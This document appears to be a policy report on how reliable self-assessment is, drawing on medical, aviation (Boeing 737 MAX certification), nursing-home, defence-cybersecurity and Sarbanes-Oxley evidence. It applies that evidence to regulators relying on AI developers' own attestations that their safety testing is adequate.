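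For the same reason, a developer's statement that its testing has improved since last year may be more reliable than a statement that its testing is adequate. In attestations, developers usually claim that their testing is adequate.

Other trainees have overrated themselves even when given a checklist of errors. In *Are Plastic Surgery Trainees Accurate Assessors of Their Own Microsurgical Skill?* (Carolan, Milling and colleagues, 2023), 27 trainees stitched a chicken's artery together and then looked for ten listed errors in a magnified photograph of the result. The 20 novices found a median of 4.5 errors in their own work, while two consultants found 7.25. The seven more experienced trainees found a median of 4.0 and the consultants 4.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experienced group may have judged themselves more accurately, but with only seven people even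 a fairly large gap might not have reached significance.

*Structured assessment of a cadaveric orthopedic surgical training program*, a pilot study of veterinary surgeons in training, found no significant average difference between self-ratings and expert ratings. But agreement on individual scores was slight at best, because some trainees overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. Across these three studies, novices rated themselves too harshly, too leniently, or a mixture of both, so a regulator could not correct for the error by subtracting a standard number of points from every self-rating.

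### Whether the measurements are fair

Some researchers think that studies of this kind make people look worse at self-assessment than they are. Ward, Gruppen and Regehr (2002), in *Measuring Self-assessment*, begin with the experts who supply the "true" score. In one study of orthopaedic residents, the agreement between expert raters was only 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If experts disagree that much with each other, no trainee can agree with all of them. There is a standard correction for this:

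corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the expert ratings)

In a study of medical students who ranked their own interviewing skills, the correction raised the average correlation from 0.43 to 0.58, which suggests that some of the weaker results in medicine partly reflect poor external measures. This does not explain the cochlear implant result, where instruments took the measurements, although the surgeons may have understood gentleness differently from how the researchers' formula defined it.

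People also use rating scales differently. Ward and colleagues imagine four students who all rate themselves 5 out of 7. The best student considers 5 a high mark and gives her classmates less, while the worst is a generous marker and gives his classmates more. All four know exactly how they rank, but nobody can tell who is better from their identical self-ratings. Developers can likewise use the word "adequate" strictly or leniently in a safety letter.

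A few people can also sharply lower the correlation for a whole group. In another invented example, 100 of 120 people rate themselves perfectly, ten good performers badly underrate themselves, and ten poor performers badly overrate themselves. The correlation is only 0.236. Most professionals may therefore be excellent judges of themselves even when the correlation is low. But a regulator with a single letter cannot tell whether the signer is one of the 100 or one of the ten who overrate themselves.

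### Whether video feedback improves accuracy

Better feedback may help doctors assess themselves more accurately. *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians* (Pattni, Scaffidi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies in which doctors watched recordings of their own performance, benchmark performances by others, or both. Self-assessment became significantly more accurate in five of the nine, though in some of these only on certain parts of the assessment.

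Benchmark videos improved the accuracy of self-ratings in three of the four studies that used them, while videos of the doctor's own performance did so in only two of eight. In one study where benchmark videos helped, 50 family medicine residents watched four recordings, ranging from poor to good, of a difficult conversation with a patient. This gave them a standard of comparison, which a recording of their own conversation could not have done. More experienced people may benefit more from watching themselves. In a study of mostly senior surgical trainees, watching their own operations helped and the benchmark did not, perhaps because they already knew what a good operation looked like.

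The evidence on established professionals is thin, as only six of the 240 participants were fully qualified attending physicians. Most studies also measured the effect immediately, so the benefit may fade. A regulator could similarly show developers worked examples of strong and weak safety evaluations before asking them to rate their own. That might work best for newer companies. It is less clear who could supply the examples for an experienced frontier developer, because few outsiders have done the same work.

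### Do the least skilled overrate themselves most?

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. In one of their tests of logical reasoning, the bottom quarter of participants scored around the 12th percentile but on average placed themselves at the 68th. The top quarter slightly underestimated their standing. Kruger and Dunning argued that doing a task well often takes the same knowledge as judging whether one has done it well. For example, someone who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and fail to notice. Later researchers call this the "dual burden".

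If this is right, self-attestation would be least reliable from the developers with the weakest safety teams, because they would be the least able to recognize that weakness. Some of the medical evidence fits this pattern. Davis and colleagues noted several studies in which the least skilled doctors rated themselves least accurately. In one of these, a study of 311 family medicine residents, the lowest quarter predicted their exam results poorly.

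Critics reply that much of the pattern would appear even if skilled and unskilled people had equal insight into their own ability. Part of it comes from regression to the mean. A test score reflects luck as well as skill, so the lowest scorers include some people who had an unusually bad day. If they rate themselves according to their usual ability, their ratings will exceed their scores and they will look overconfident. Similarly, good luck makes some of the highest scorers look underconfident. The pattern weakens when researchers use one set of questions to rank people and a separate set to calculate how far they misjudged themselves.

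The rest may come from people's general tendency to think they are better than average. Suppose that nobody in a group knows how well they did, and everyone guesses the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, will overrate themselves by about 53 points, and the top quarter, at about the 88th, will underrate themselves by about 23. This pattern closely resembles Kruger and Dunning's result, even though nobody in the group has more insight than anyone else. Ward and colleagues make the same point about regression, noting that low scorers would overestimate themselves even if a random number generator produced the self-ratings.

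Dunning, Kruger and their co-authors have answered these criticisms. *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (Dunning, Banner and colleagues, 2006) reports five studies in which poor performers still failed to recognise how badly they had done, both in real-life settings and when the researchers rewarded accurate estimates. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* also cites two of the original 1999 experiments as evidence against a purely statistical explanation. The result on incentives makes boasting a less likely cause. It is less decisive against the statistical critique, because a reward for accuracy cannot help people who have no information about how well they did.

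The most direct test so far supports the critics. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave 151 current and former university students visual reasoning puzzles. They measured skill with 48 puzzles and self-knowledge with a separate 90, which limited regression to the mean. Participants rated their confidence after each of the 90 puzzles, which showed whether they were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The researchers also calculated how much of the information behind each answer participants used when judging it.

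The usual pattern of overestimation appeared, but it came overwhelmingly from differences in performance rather than from the dual burden. Poor performers were less confident than good performers, as they should have been. They had less information, but used it about as efficiently as anyone else. The results cover only one type of puzzle, with two possible answers, and judging a safety evaluation is a very different task. A tester who has never heard of a certain kind of failure might still suffer from a dual burden.

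Motives may also affect self-ratings. Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, had people solve visual puns and then changed how much the task seemed to reflect on them personally. The unskilled overestimated themselves less when the task seemed less relevant to them. Safety work is highly relevant to staff who have built their careers on being good at it, so the less skilled among them may overestimate themselves more.

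A regulator does not have to settle this dispute. As *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) notes, confidence can depart systematically from performance where independent feedback is weak, whichever explanation is correct. On both accounts, weak performers often rate themselves not far below strong ones, so a high rating does little to distinguish them. Both accounts also imply that the size of the error depends on skill, which the regulator does not know. To correct the rating, she would need an external measure of skill, which would leave her with less need for the rating.

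In the puzzle experiment, more confident people did better on the whole, which contradicts the popular version of the finding, that confident people are probably incompetent. A regulator who marked down every confident letter would be treating weak evidence of skill as evidence against it.

The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If weak teams lack the knowledge to see their own mistakes, training them in safety testing should also make their attestations more accurate. If they are mostly guessing, starting from a favorable view of themselves, showing them their measured results might be enough. Either remedy requires someone to measure their performance.

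### Noticing the limits of one's skill in the moment

A deeper objection is that these studies measure the wrong thing. Fraundorf and colleagues distinguish calibration, how well people predict their overall performance, from resolution, how well they can tell their stronger work from their weaker work. A doctor who thinks 10 percent of her first diagnoses are wrong is well calibrated if 10 percent are wrong, and she has good resolution if she can pick out the doubtful ones. The medical education researchers Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr argue that doctors rarely need to rate their overall ability. Doctors keep patients safe by recognising difficult cases, slowing down, and looking something up or asking a colleague.

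There is decent evidence that people can tell which questions they are likely to get wrong. When Eva and Regehr gave people test questions, they took longer over the ones they got wrong. They also avoided questions they were likely to miss, and when choosing among subjects, they put their stronger ones first. In similar experiments that Fraundorf and colleagues describe, participants lost money for wrong answers but not for leaving a question blank. When the experimenters later made them answer everything, they did much worse on the questions they had skipped.

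This evidence gives some support to relying on developers. A safety team might rate its overall competence inaccurately and still notice when a model behaves in a way the team does not understand. If the team then stops and calls in a specialist, its poor self-rating has done no harm. On this view, a regulator should pay less attention to what a company says about its overall competence and more to whether its staff pause tests, report doubts and seek outside help. Those actions leave records, which the regulator could ask to see.

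But an attestation is a claim about overall level, so the regulator needs calibration (accurate overall self-ratings), even if the testers themselves mostly need resolution (the ability to tell their better work from their worse). People can also judge their work in the moment only if there is something to notice. The cochlear implant surgeons could not tell their better insertion from their worse one, so they failed a test of resolution as well as one of overall self-rating. People answering a quiz can sense that an answer does not come to mind, but someone evaluating a new AI model may get no such signal, because a dangerous ability that the test misses looks the same as one the model does not have.

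Fraundorf and colleagues report that people sometimes fail to seek help even when their confidence is low, partly because asking takes time and exposes them to the judgment of colleagues and supervisors. Both deterrents apply to a tester with three days left before a launch.

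## What aviation shows about pilots' self-ratings and manufacturers' self-certification

Airline pilots get more regular feedback on their skill than most doctors do, because examiners test them in simulators throughout their careers. If feedback makes self-ratings accurate, pilots should judge themselves fairly well. Aviation also offers evidence about companies, because the US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, and official investigators have studied in detail how that arrangement failed at Boeing.

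### What pilots believe about flying without automation

In a modern airliner, computers do much of the flying. If they fail, the pilots have to fly from "raw data", basic readings such as heading, speed and altitude. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, tested how well 30 pilots at US airlines could do this. Seventeen were captains, and the pilots had two to 16 years' experience in their aircraft and role. Each flew five manoeuvres in an advanced simulator without a briefing: a takeoff, an engine failure during takeoff, a holding pattern (circling while waiting to land), an instrument approach, and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away.

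An examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 met the standard for the US airline transport pilot licence, which captains must hold. A 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, and a 1 could mean a crash.

In a survey, all 30 pilots agreed that they could fly a takeoff, an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data alone, and 53 percent agreed strongly. But their average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre. It ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs, where pilots often use the basic instruments, to less than 2.4 for holding, where they almost never do. Gillen concluded that the pilots had "a false sense of confidence".

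That conclusion is probably right, but the survey supports it less firmly than it seems to. The pilots agreed that they *could* fly the manoeuvres, but the survey didn't ask how well. A pilot who earned a 3 did fly the manoeuvre, with a few errors that he quickly fixed. Gillen also writes that the survey answers did not correlate with the grades, but gives no coefficient, and answers on which everyone agrees can hardly separate good pilots from bad ones. The study is therefore better evidence of bias than of a low correlation.

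Nearly four in five of the pilots agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined over time. A single test cannot confirm a decline for any one pilot, but the low grades are consistent with it. The pilots seem to have judged the direction of change in their skills better than their current level, like the surgical trainees who could see their own improvement but could not tell how good they were.

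A later experiment had more mixed results. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off, but the group's ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact.

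The pilots' mental skills had declined more. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking it off. The researchers also secretly introduced instrument faults. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

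These results do not necessarily contradict Gillen's. Casner and colleagues counted sizeable deviations, such as speed errors of 10 knots, whereas Gillen's examiner graded against a licensing standard and included an engine failure. The studies suggest that "manual flying" is several skills that fade at different rates. A pilot who still handles the controls well could easily conclude that his other flying skills are intact too.

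Casner and colleagues collected two kinds of self-report from pilots, though neither was a rating of their own skill. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings during their airline's training handled the faults no better than the others. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter also asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else, and those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). With only 16 pilots, that correlation is imprecise, but it fits the idea that people report simple facts about themselves more reliably than they judge their own ability. The finding about practice suggests caution when a company says its staff have practised for emergencies, since that can be true even if the practice didn't help.

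Self-reports can also show what an examiner's grades miss. *The interconnection between evaluated and self-assessed performance in full flight simulator training* (Tuhkala, Heilala and colleagues, 2023) compared eight new graduates with eight experienced captains on two simulated flights with sudden technical faults. Instructors found no significant difference in performance, although with eight people in each group they could have missed a fairly large one. In their own accounts, the graduates found both tasks easy and underestimated the risks, while the captains were more cautious and discussed what could have gone wrong. An airline deciding whom to trust in an unfamiliar emergency might want to know about this difference, even if both groups had passed.

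All three studies are small, and pilots may behave differently in a simulator than in the air, so the studies do not show how much pilots in general overrate themselves. But they give little reason to think that professionals who get regular feedback on some skills will also accurately judge the skills they don't practise.

### Why a licence depends on an examiner

Regulators require pilots to pass regular tests instead of asking them whether they are still competent. European rules require an assessment every six months, which covers teamwork and other non-technical skills as well as aircraft handling. The pilot flies a simulator session that includes emergencies too dangerous to practise in the air, and an examiner grades it. A pilot who fails gets more training and another test, and repeated failure can end a career.

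This system has its own weaknesses. Gillen's pilots were all working for airlines, so they had presumably passed their regular checks. Their airlines mostly did not train or encourage raw-data flying, and an examiner cannot find a weakness in a skill that the check leaves out. Pilots also expect trouble more in a simulator than on an ordinary flight, as Tuhkala and colleagues point out, so a check may overstate how well they would handle a real surprise. Gillen reduced this problem by not telling the pilots beforehand what they would fly. An AI regulator who tested a developer's safety team on problems with known answers would have similar reasons to vary the problems and keep them secret.

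Still, the checks give an aviation regulator evidence of competence that an AI regulator lacks. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires the people who test frontier models to pass an examination, so the developer alone decides who is qualified to judge its models.

### How Boeing employees certify aircraft for the government

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs far fewer engineers than it would need to certify an airliner alone, so it delegates part of the work to manufacturers through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who perform certain tasks on the FAA's behalf. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". The agency authorises the unit for a fixed period, and in May 2025 it renewed that authorisation for three years.

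A new Boeing model needs a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules. The FAA decides which parts of the design to examine itself and which to leave to the unit. Unit members check Boeing's analyses and test results against the rules and record whether the design complies. The FAA then decides whether to issue the certificate, relying partly on their findings.

The second stage begins when the factory starts building the model. Each finished aeroplane needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate. A unit member inspects the aircraft and its records and signs the certificate if the FAA has delegated that task; otherwise, an FAA inspector does. The FAA audits the unit in either case and can take tasks back.

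This arrangement is stricter than self-attestation by an AI developer, because detailed technical rules already exist and a unit member is supposed to refuse an aircraft that doesn't meet them. But the unit member works for the company that wants to deliver the aircraft.

### What investigators found after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had approved the design in March 2017. Investigators traced both crashes partly to flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot and was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

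*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. A statement that Boeing had complied would therefore have been broadly true. But the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an old type of aircraft (the first 737 dated from 1967). The FAA also approved the design without completely understanding Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, one of its most dangerous parts, and gained that understanding only after the first crash.

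The audit also found that the ODA's structure did not make unit members independent enough. The FAA (2020) alleged that managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant put undue pressure on employees who were acting for the government. Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such allegations, the FAA announced. The agency's own engineers also had difficulty, because the same office had to both certify Boeing's aircraft and oversee the unit.

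The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, blames engineers' faulty assumptions, management's lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had grown too close to Boeing. Boeing's failures therefore included both honest error and silence, and an AI regulator has to worry about both. According to the report, even the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. His approval may have been sincere, but it would have given the FAA very little evidence that MCAS was safe.

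A regulator's experts who can check a manufacturer's claims are also of limited use if their managers side with the manufacturer. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes the committee's finding that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

### What the law changed in 2020

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects for its ODA unit. The law protects unit members' right to speak directly to the FAA and prohibits a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about a design, including systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must examine the assumptions about how pilots will respond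 before it delegates work on critical design features.

The FAA's approval of the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026 gives some idea of how the agency now works. The FAA (2026) says it "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other safety-critical areas, and required changes to the flight-control software and the engine anti-ice system. The review took almost a decade, although some of that time was spent on technical problems rather than paperwork. The FAA approved the larger MAX 10 in October after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

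### From the door-plug accident to the return of Boeing's powers

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland. None of the 177 people on board was seriously injured. The aircraft had taken off without four essential bolts, according to Aviacionaldia's *FAA proposes $3.1 million fine against Boeing for safety violations* (2025).

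FAA inspectors, not Boeing, had certified this aircraft. The agency had taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for every MAX in 2019, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. MPR News (2025) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed a combination of lapses at Boeing and ineffective FAA inspections and audits. The FAA's final certification did not make up for poor supervision of the production work before it.

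The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and increased its inspections. An audit that had begun before the accident then found several weaknesses in the agency's oversight, including that it did not use data to choose what to audit (AIN, 2024). The DOT OIG (2024) also reported that FAA managers had started a request to expand the Boeing unit's powers without knowing that investigations into alleged pressure on its members were under way. The agency held the most relevant evidence about the unit's independence, but those managers had not received it.

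Pressure on the unit continued after the 2020 law. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It had found hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing and a supplier, and Boeing had presented two unairworthy aircraft for certificates. A Boeing employee outside the unit had also pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. That determination counts in favour of delegation, because an employee of the manufacturer did identify the problem. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Boeing paid in full in January 2026.

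The FAA had begun returning certification powers to Boeing in September 2025, the same month it proposed the fines. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, under terms set out by the FAA (2025). This was a rough experiment, because the same factories were producing the same models throughout. If Boeing's signers had been more lenient than the government's, production quality findings might have differed between the two sets of weeks. After eight months, the FAA said the findings had been "comparable" whoever signed. From 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft again, but kept its own inspections and audits.

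Few regulators have tested a company's self-certification so directly, and the method is a good one, but it still leaves some doubt. The FAA's announcement gives no figures. Boeing knew that the trial would decide whether it got its powers back, so its staff had a strong reason to be careful. Similar findings show only that the two groups of signers were about equally strict. Both could have missed the same rare defect, and FAA inspectors had certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft. The trial also covered the inspection of finished aircraft, whereas the fault in MCAS was in the design.

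Production has since grown. The FAA raised the monthly cap to 42 aircraft in 2025, and by May 2026 it supported Boeing's plan to build 47 a month (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). In November the inspector general opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers. The office last audited oversight of suppliers in 2008, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

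### The conditions on which delegation depends

One argument for delegating certification is that it frees inspectors' time. If FAA inspectors had to sign off every one of 47 aircraft a month, they would have less time to watch the factory floor, where mechanics can leave out bolts. When the FAA returned Boeing's certification powers, one reason it gave was that inspectors could then look for problems earlier in production. Another argument is that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider can, much as frontier developers know their models.

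The strongest argument for delegating certification to manufacturers' employees is that American aviation became extremely safe while relying on it. Even in a critical audit of the MAX, the inspector general began by calling the FAA's safety record excellent. Delegation can therefore coexist with a high level of safety, but the record doesn't show how much delegation contributed, because airliners also benefited from detailed design rules, trained crews, independent accident investigation and decades of experience with similar machines.

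The Boeing case suggests what successful delegation requires. Unit members must be able to refuse an aircraft without harming their careers. The company must tell the regulator about important changes, and the regulator needs enough of its own engineers to understand them, and managers who will listen to those engineers. It also needs an independent record of results, so it can notice when the company's findings become too favourable, and the power to take the work back. The FAA had that power throughout, but in 2017 it did not understand MCAS well enough to see a reason to use it.

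AI developers currently meet fewer of these conditions. No regulator approves the person who signs a Californian safety framework or an EU declaration of conformity. The rules for frontier models also leave many thresholds to the developer, so even a fully independent employee would have less to measure the model against than a Boeing unit member has. However, the EU's AI Office can evaluate models itself, and testing an AI model may cost much less than a test flight. The office could borrow the FAA's alternating method by rerunning a random share of a developer's evaluations and comparing the findings.

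### What confidential incident reports are good for

Aviation makes its best use of self-reports when they don't require anyone to vouch for their own safety or competence. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so reports do not go first to the regulator that could punish the sender. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before they share a report. They look for patterns, such as several crews misreading the same chart, and warn the people who can fix the problem.

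Confidentiality alone might not persuade a pilot to report flying at the wrong altitude, because the FAA could learn of it from radar. The scheme therefore adds limited immunity. If she reports an unintentional violation within ten days and has no other violation on her record from the past five years, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, though it can still record that she broke the rule. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.

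These reports are useful because they rely on information people can give reliably. The pilot has to describe what happened, not rate her own ability, and often only she and her colleague know about it. A near miss leaves no wreckage, so without her report there might be nothing to investigate. Boeing's workers are in a similar position, and the FAA says its inspectors will monitor whether they can report safety problems without fear of retaliation.

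The same features make the reports a poor measure of competence. An airline whose pilots file many reports may have careless pilots, or honest ones who notice their errors. A pilot who never realises he has set the wrong course has nothing to report. Some people probably file mainly to gain immunity, and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported, so the reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Because the names are removed, the FAA also cannot use the reports to judge a particular pilot, a task it leaves to examiners.

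Neither California nor the EU requires AI developers to report near misses. A confidential reporting scheme could help fill that gap if it were run by a body with no power to punish developers. But if regulators judged developers' competence by how many near misses they reported, developers would have a reason to report fewer.

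## What happened when other organisations reported on their own compliance

Companies sign attestations, but most research on self-ratings concerns individuals. A company could judge itself more or less accurately than its staff judge themselves, and Boeing's history alone cannot show which is more common. In several other fields, researchers and officials have compared what organisations reported about themselves with records that someone else kept.

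### How a company's judgement differs from a person's

A company has some advantages over a doctor who rates herself from memory. It can run tests, keep records of how its earlier judgements turned out, and ask several people instead of one. Averaging several opinions helps if people err in different directions. If each of n people typically misjudges a score by σ points, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is:

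σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose five safety testers are each typically wrong by 20 points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their ratings will typically be wrong by about 9 points. If their errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because they trained together and use the same tests, the average will typically be wrong by about 15.5 points, and adding more testers with the same background could not bring this below 14. Averaging also doesn't remove a shared bias, so if all five overrate the team by 20 points, their average will too.

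A company is at a disadvantage because its testers have to pass what they know up to the executive who signs. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser reported in 1970 that people were more willing to give a stranger good news than bad news. In a company, a warning may have to go through several people, each of whom has to work with the next. If it goes through four managers and each passes on 80 percent of warnings, only 41 percent reach the executive.

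Executives usually benefit from a favourable compliance report, so when one turns out to be wrong, comparing it with what was later found seldom shows whether the organisation misjudged its compliance or knew about problems and didn't disclose them.

### Nursing homes and serious falls

American nursing homes must record in regular assessments whether a resident has had a fall that caused a major injury, such as a broken hip. The government uses these assessments to calculate each home's fall rate, which it publishes on a website. UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website* describes the site as a go-to resource for families. Families therefore judge each home by data the home itself reported. But a resident with a broken hip normally goes to hospital, and the hospital bills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older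 people. That bill is a second record of the fall, and the home does not control it.

Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, linked hospital claims to nursing homes' own reports for 2011 to 2015. They found 150,828 major-injury falls in the claims, of which the homes had reported 57.5 percent on the item used to measure quality, according to the trade publication McKnight's. Homes reported 62.9 percent of falls among long-stay residents and 47.2 percent among short-stay ones. The correlation between homes' fall rates in the claims and in their own reports was only 0.22. This is no higher than the average correlation for medical students' ratings of their own skills, although the homes only had to record an event.

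Nursing homes have continued to underreport harm to residents. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, counted 98,669 hospital stays after major-injury falls among long-stay residents and found that homes had reported 60.0 percent of them. Homes had reported 67.7 percent of severe pressure ulcers. Federal inspectors made a similar comparison in 2025 and published the result in HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed to Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*. For-profit homes, chains and larger homes failed to report most often.

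The inspectors also found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls. Some of this pattern would appear even without deliberate concealment, because every fall a home leaves out lowers its published rate. Some omissions are probably clerical, such as when a resident goes to hospital and never returns. Whatever the cause, a home that has nine serious falls and reports three looks safer to families than a home of the same size that has four and reports them all.

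Homes in Sanghavi and Chen's lowest-reporting group reported 33.0 percent of falls, while those in the highest group reported 94.3 percent. McKnight's quotes the researchers as concluding that "accurate reporting is achievable, although the circumstances that allow it remain unclear". Sanghavi thinks large-scale inspection would cost too much and wants the government to check homes' reports against the hospital claims it already holds.

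### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, and many hold sensitive government information. Those that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, must meet 110 security requirements. Under the Pentagon's scoring method, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203. Most companies calculate their own score and enter it in a government database.

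DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026) recounts that MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts contractor, entered a score of 104 when its actual score was −142, and that it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. Even if the original score was an honest mistake, the company left it uncorrected for most of a year after learning it was wrong. According to the Justice Department's account of the settlement, an outside consultant told the company its real score in July 2022, but it did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena.

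One extreme case cannot show how often contractors get their scores wrong, and the broader evidence is patchier than for nursing homes. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In a more recent industry survey reported by MeriTalk, only 63 percent of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they had passed at the first attempt, although 97 percent had hired a service provider or adviser to help them prepare. Companies that volunteer early for an assessment are presumably more confident than most, so the failure rate among other contractors could be higher. The survey results are also self-reported.

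Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported in August that contractors were also questioning their own scores, even as those scores reached a record high. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reported similar findings from surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both firms sell compliance products or services to contractors, so they have some interest in finding a gap between contractors' confidence and what they can prove.

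The Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, or CMMC, in 2020 to check whether companies were meeting the requirements. It has three levels:

- At Level 1, for basic contract information, companies assess themselves against 15 requirements every year.
- At Level 2, they must meet all 110. Some may assess themselves, but those with defence-related information need an assessment by an accredited outside organisation every three years.
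- At Level 3, for the most critical information, 24 more requirements apply and government assessors do the work.

At every level the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

The first phase began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second phase, due in November 2026, would have made outside assessments a general condition of many contracts. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase and set up a task force to review the programme, according to a notice from its chief information officer (DoD CIO). In the meantime it is enforcing the rules through self-assessments and selected government-led assessments. Officials drafting new contracts may now require only the self-assessed versions of Levels 1 and 2, according to the law firm Troutman (2026).

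Cost was the main reason for the change. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, on "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses, which make up roughly three quarters of the supplier base. The Pentagon had earlier estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. Capacity was also a concern. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors, and that issuing many waivers to get round a shortage could undermine the programme.

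DefenseScoop reported that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), which is unsurprising because many responses came from companies that would have had to pay. Davies also made a better argument, that the programme relied too much on assessments at a single point in time. A certificate valid for three years is little evidence of the state of a network that changes every week. But The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and has an obvious interest in the outcome, told the Pentagon that contractors had already tried self-assessment and that it had failed. In late October the task force set out several short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

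One feature of the older scoring system is worth copying whatever happens to CMMC. According to the consultancy ITG, the Pentagon's method assigns "low" confidence to a contractor's own score and reserves medium and high confidence for government assessments. A contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also requires the government to record which organisation did the assessment when it posts one of its own scores. An official who looks up a contractor can therefore tell whether a score of 104 came from the contractor or from a government assessment. A regulator could label AI developers' safety claims in the same way at almost no cost.

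### What auditors found in companies' financial controls

Since 2004 the United States has had something close to a natural comparison between self-assessment and outside testing. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor test the controls and give a separate opinion, while smaller ones need only the managers' assessment.

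Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham used records from audits in the first two years of Section 404 to see who had found each flaw. In *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011), they reported that auditors had found about three quarters of the flaws still unrepaired at the end of the year, mostly by testing the controls. Companies also tended to rate flaws as less serious than the auditors did. The three-quarters figure somewhat overstates the auditors' share, because it leaves out flaws that companies found and fixed during the year. Even so, the companies missed many flaws, although they had already examined their own controls and knew that an auditor was coming.

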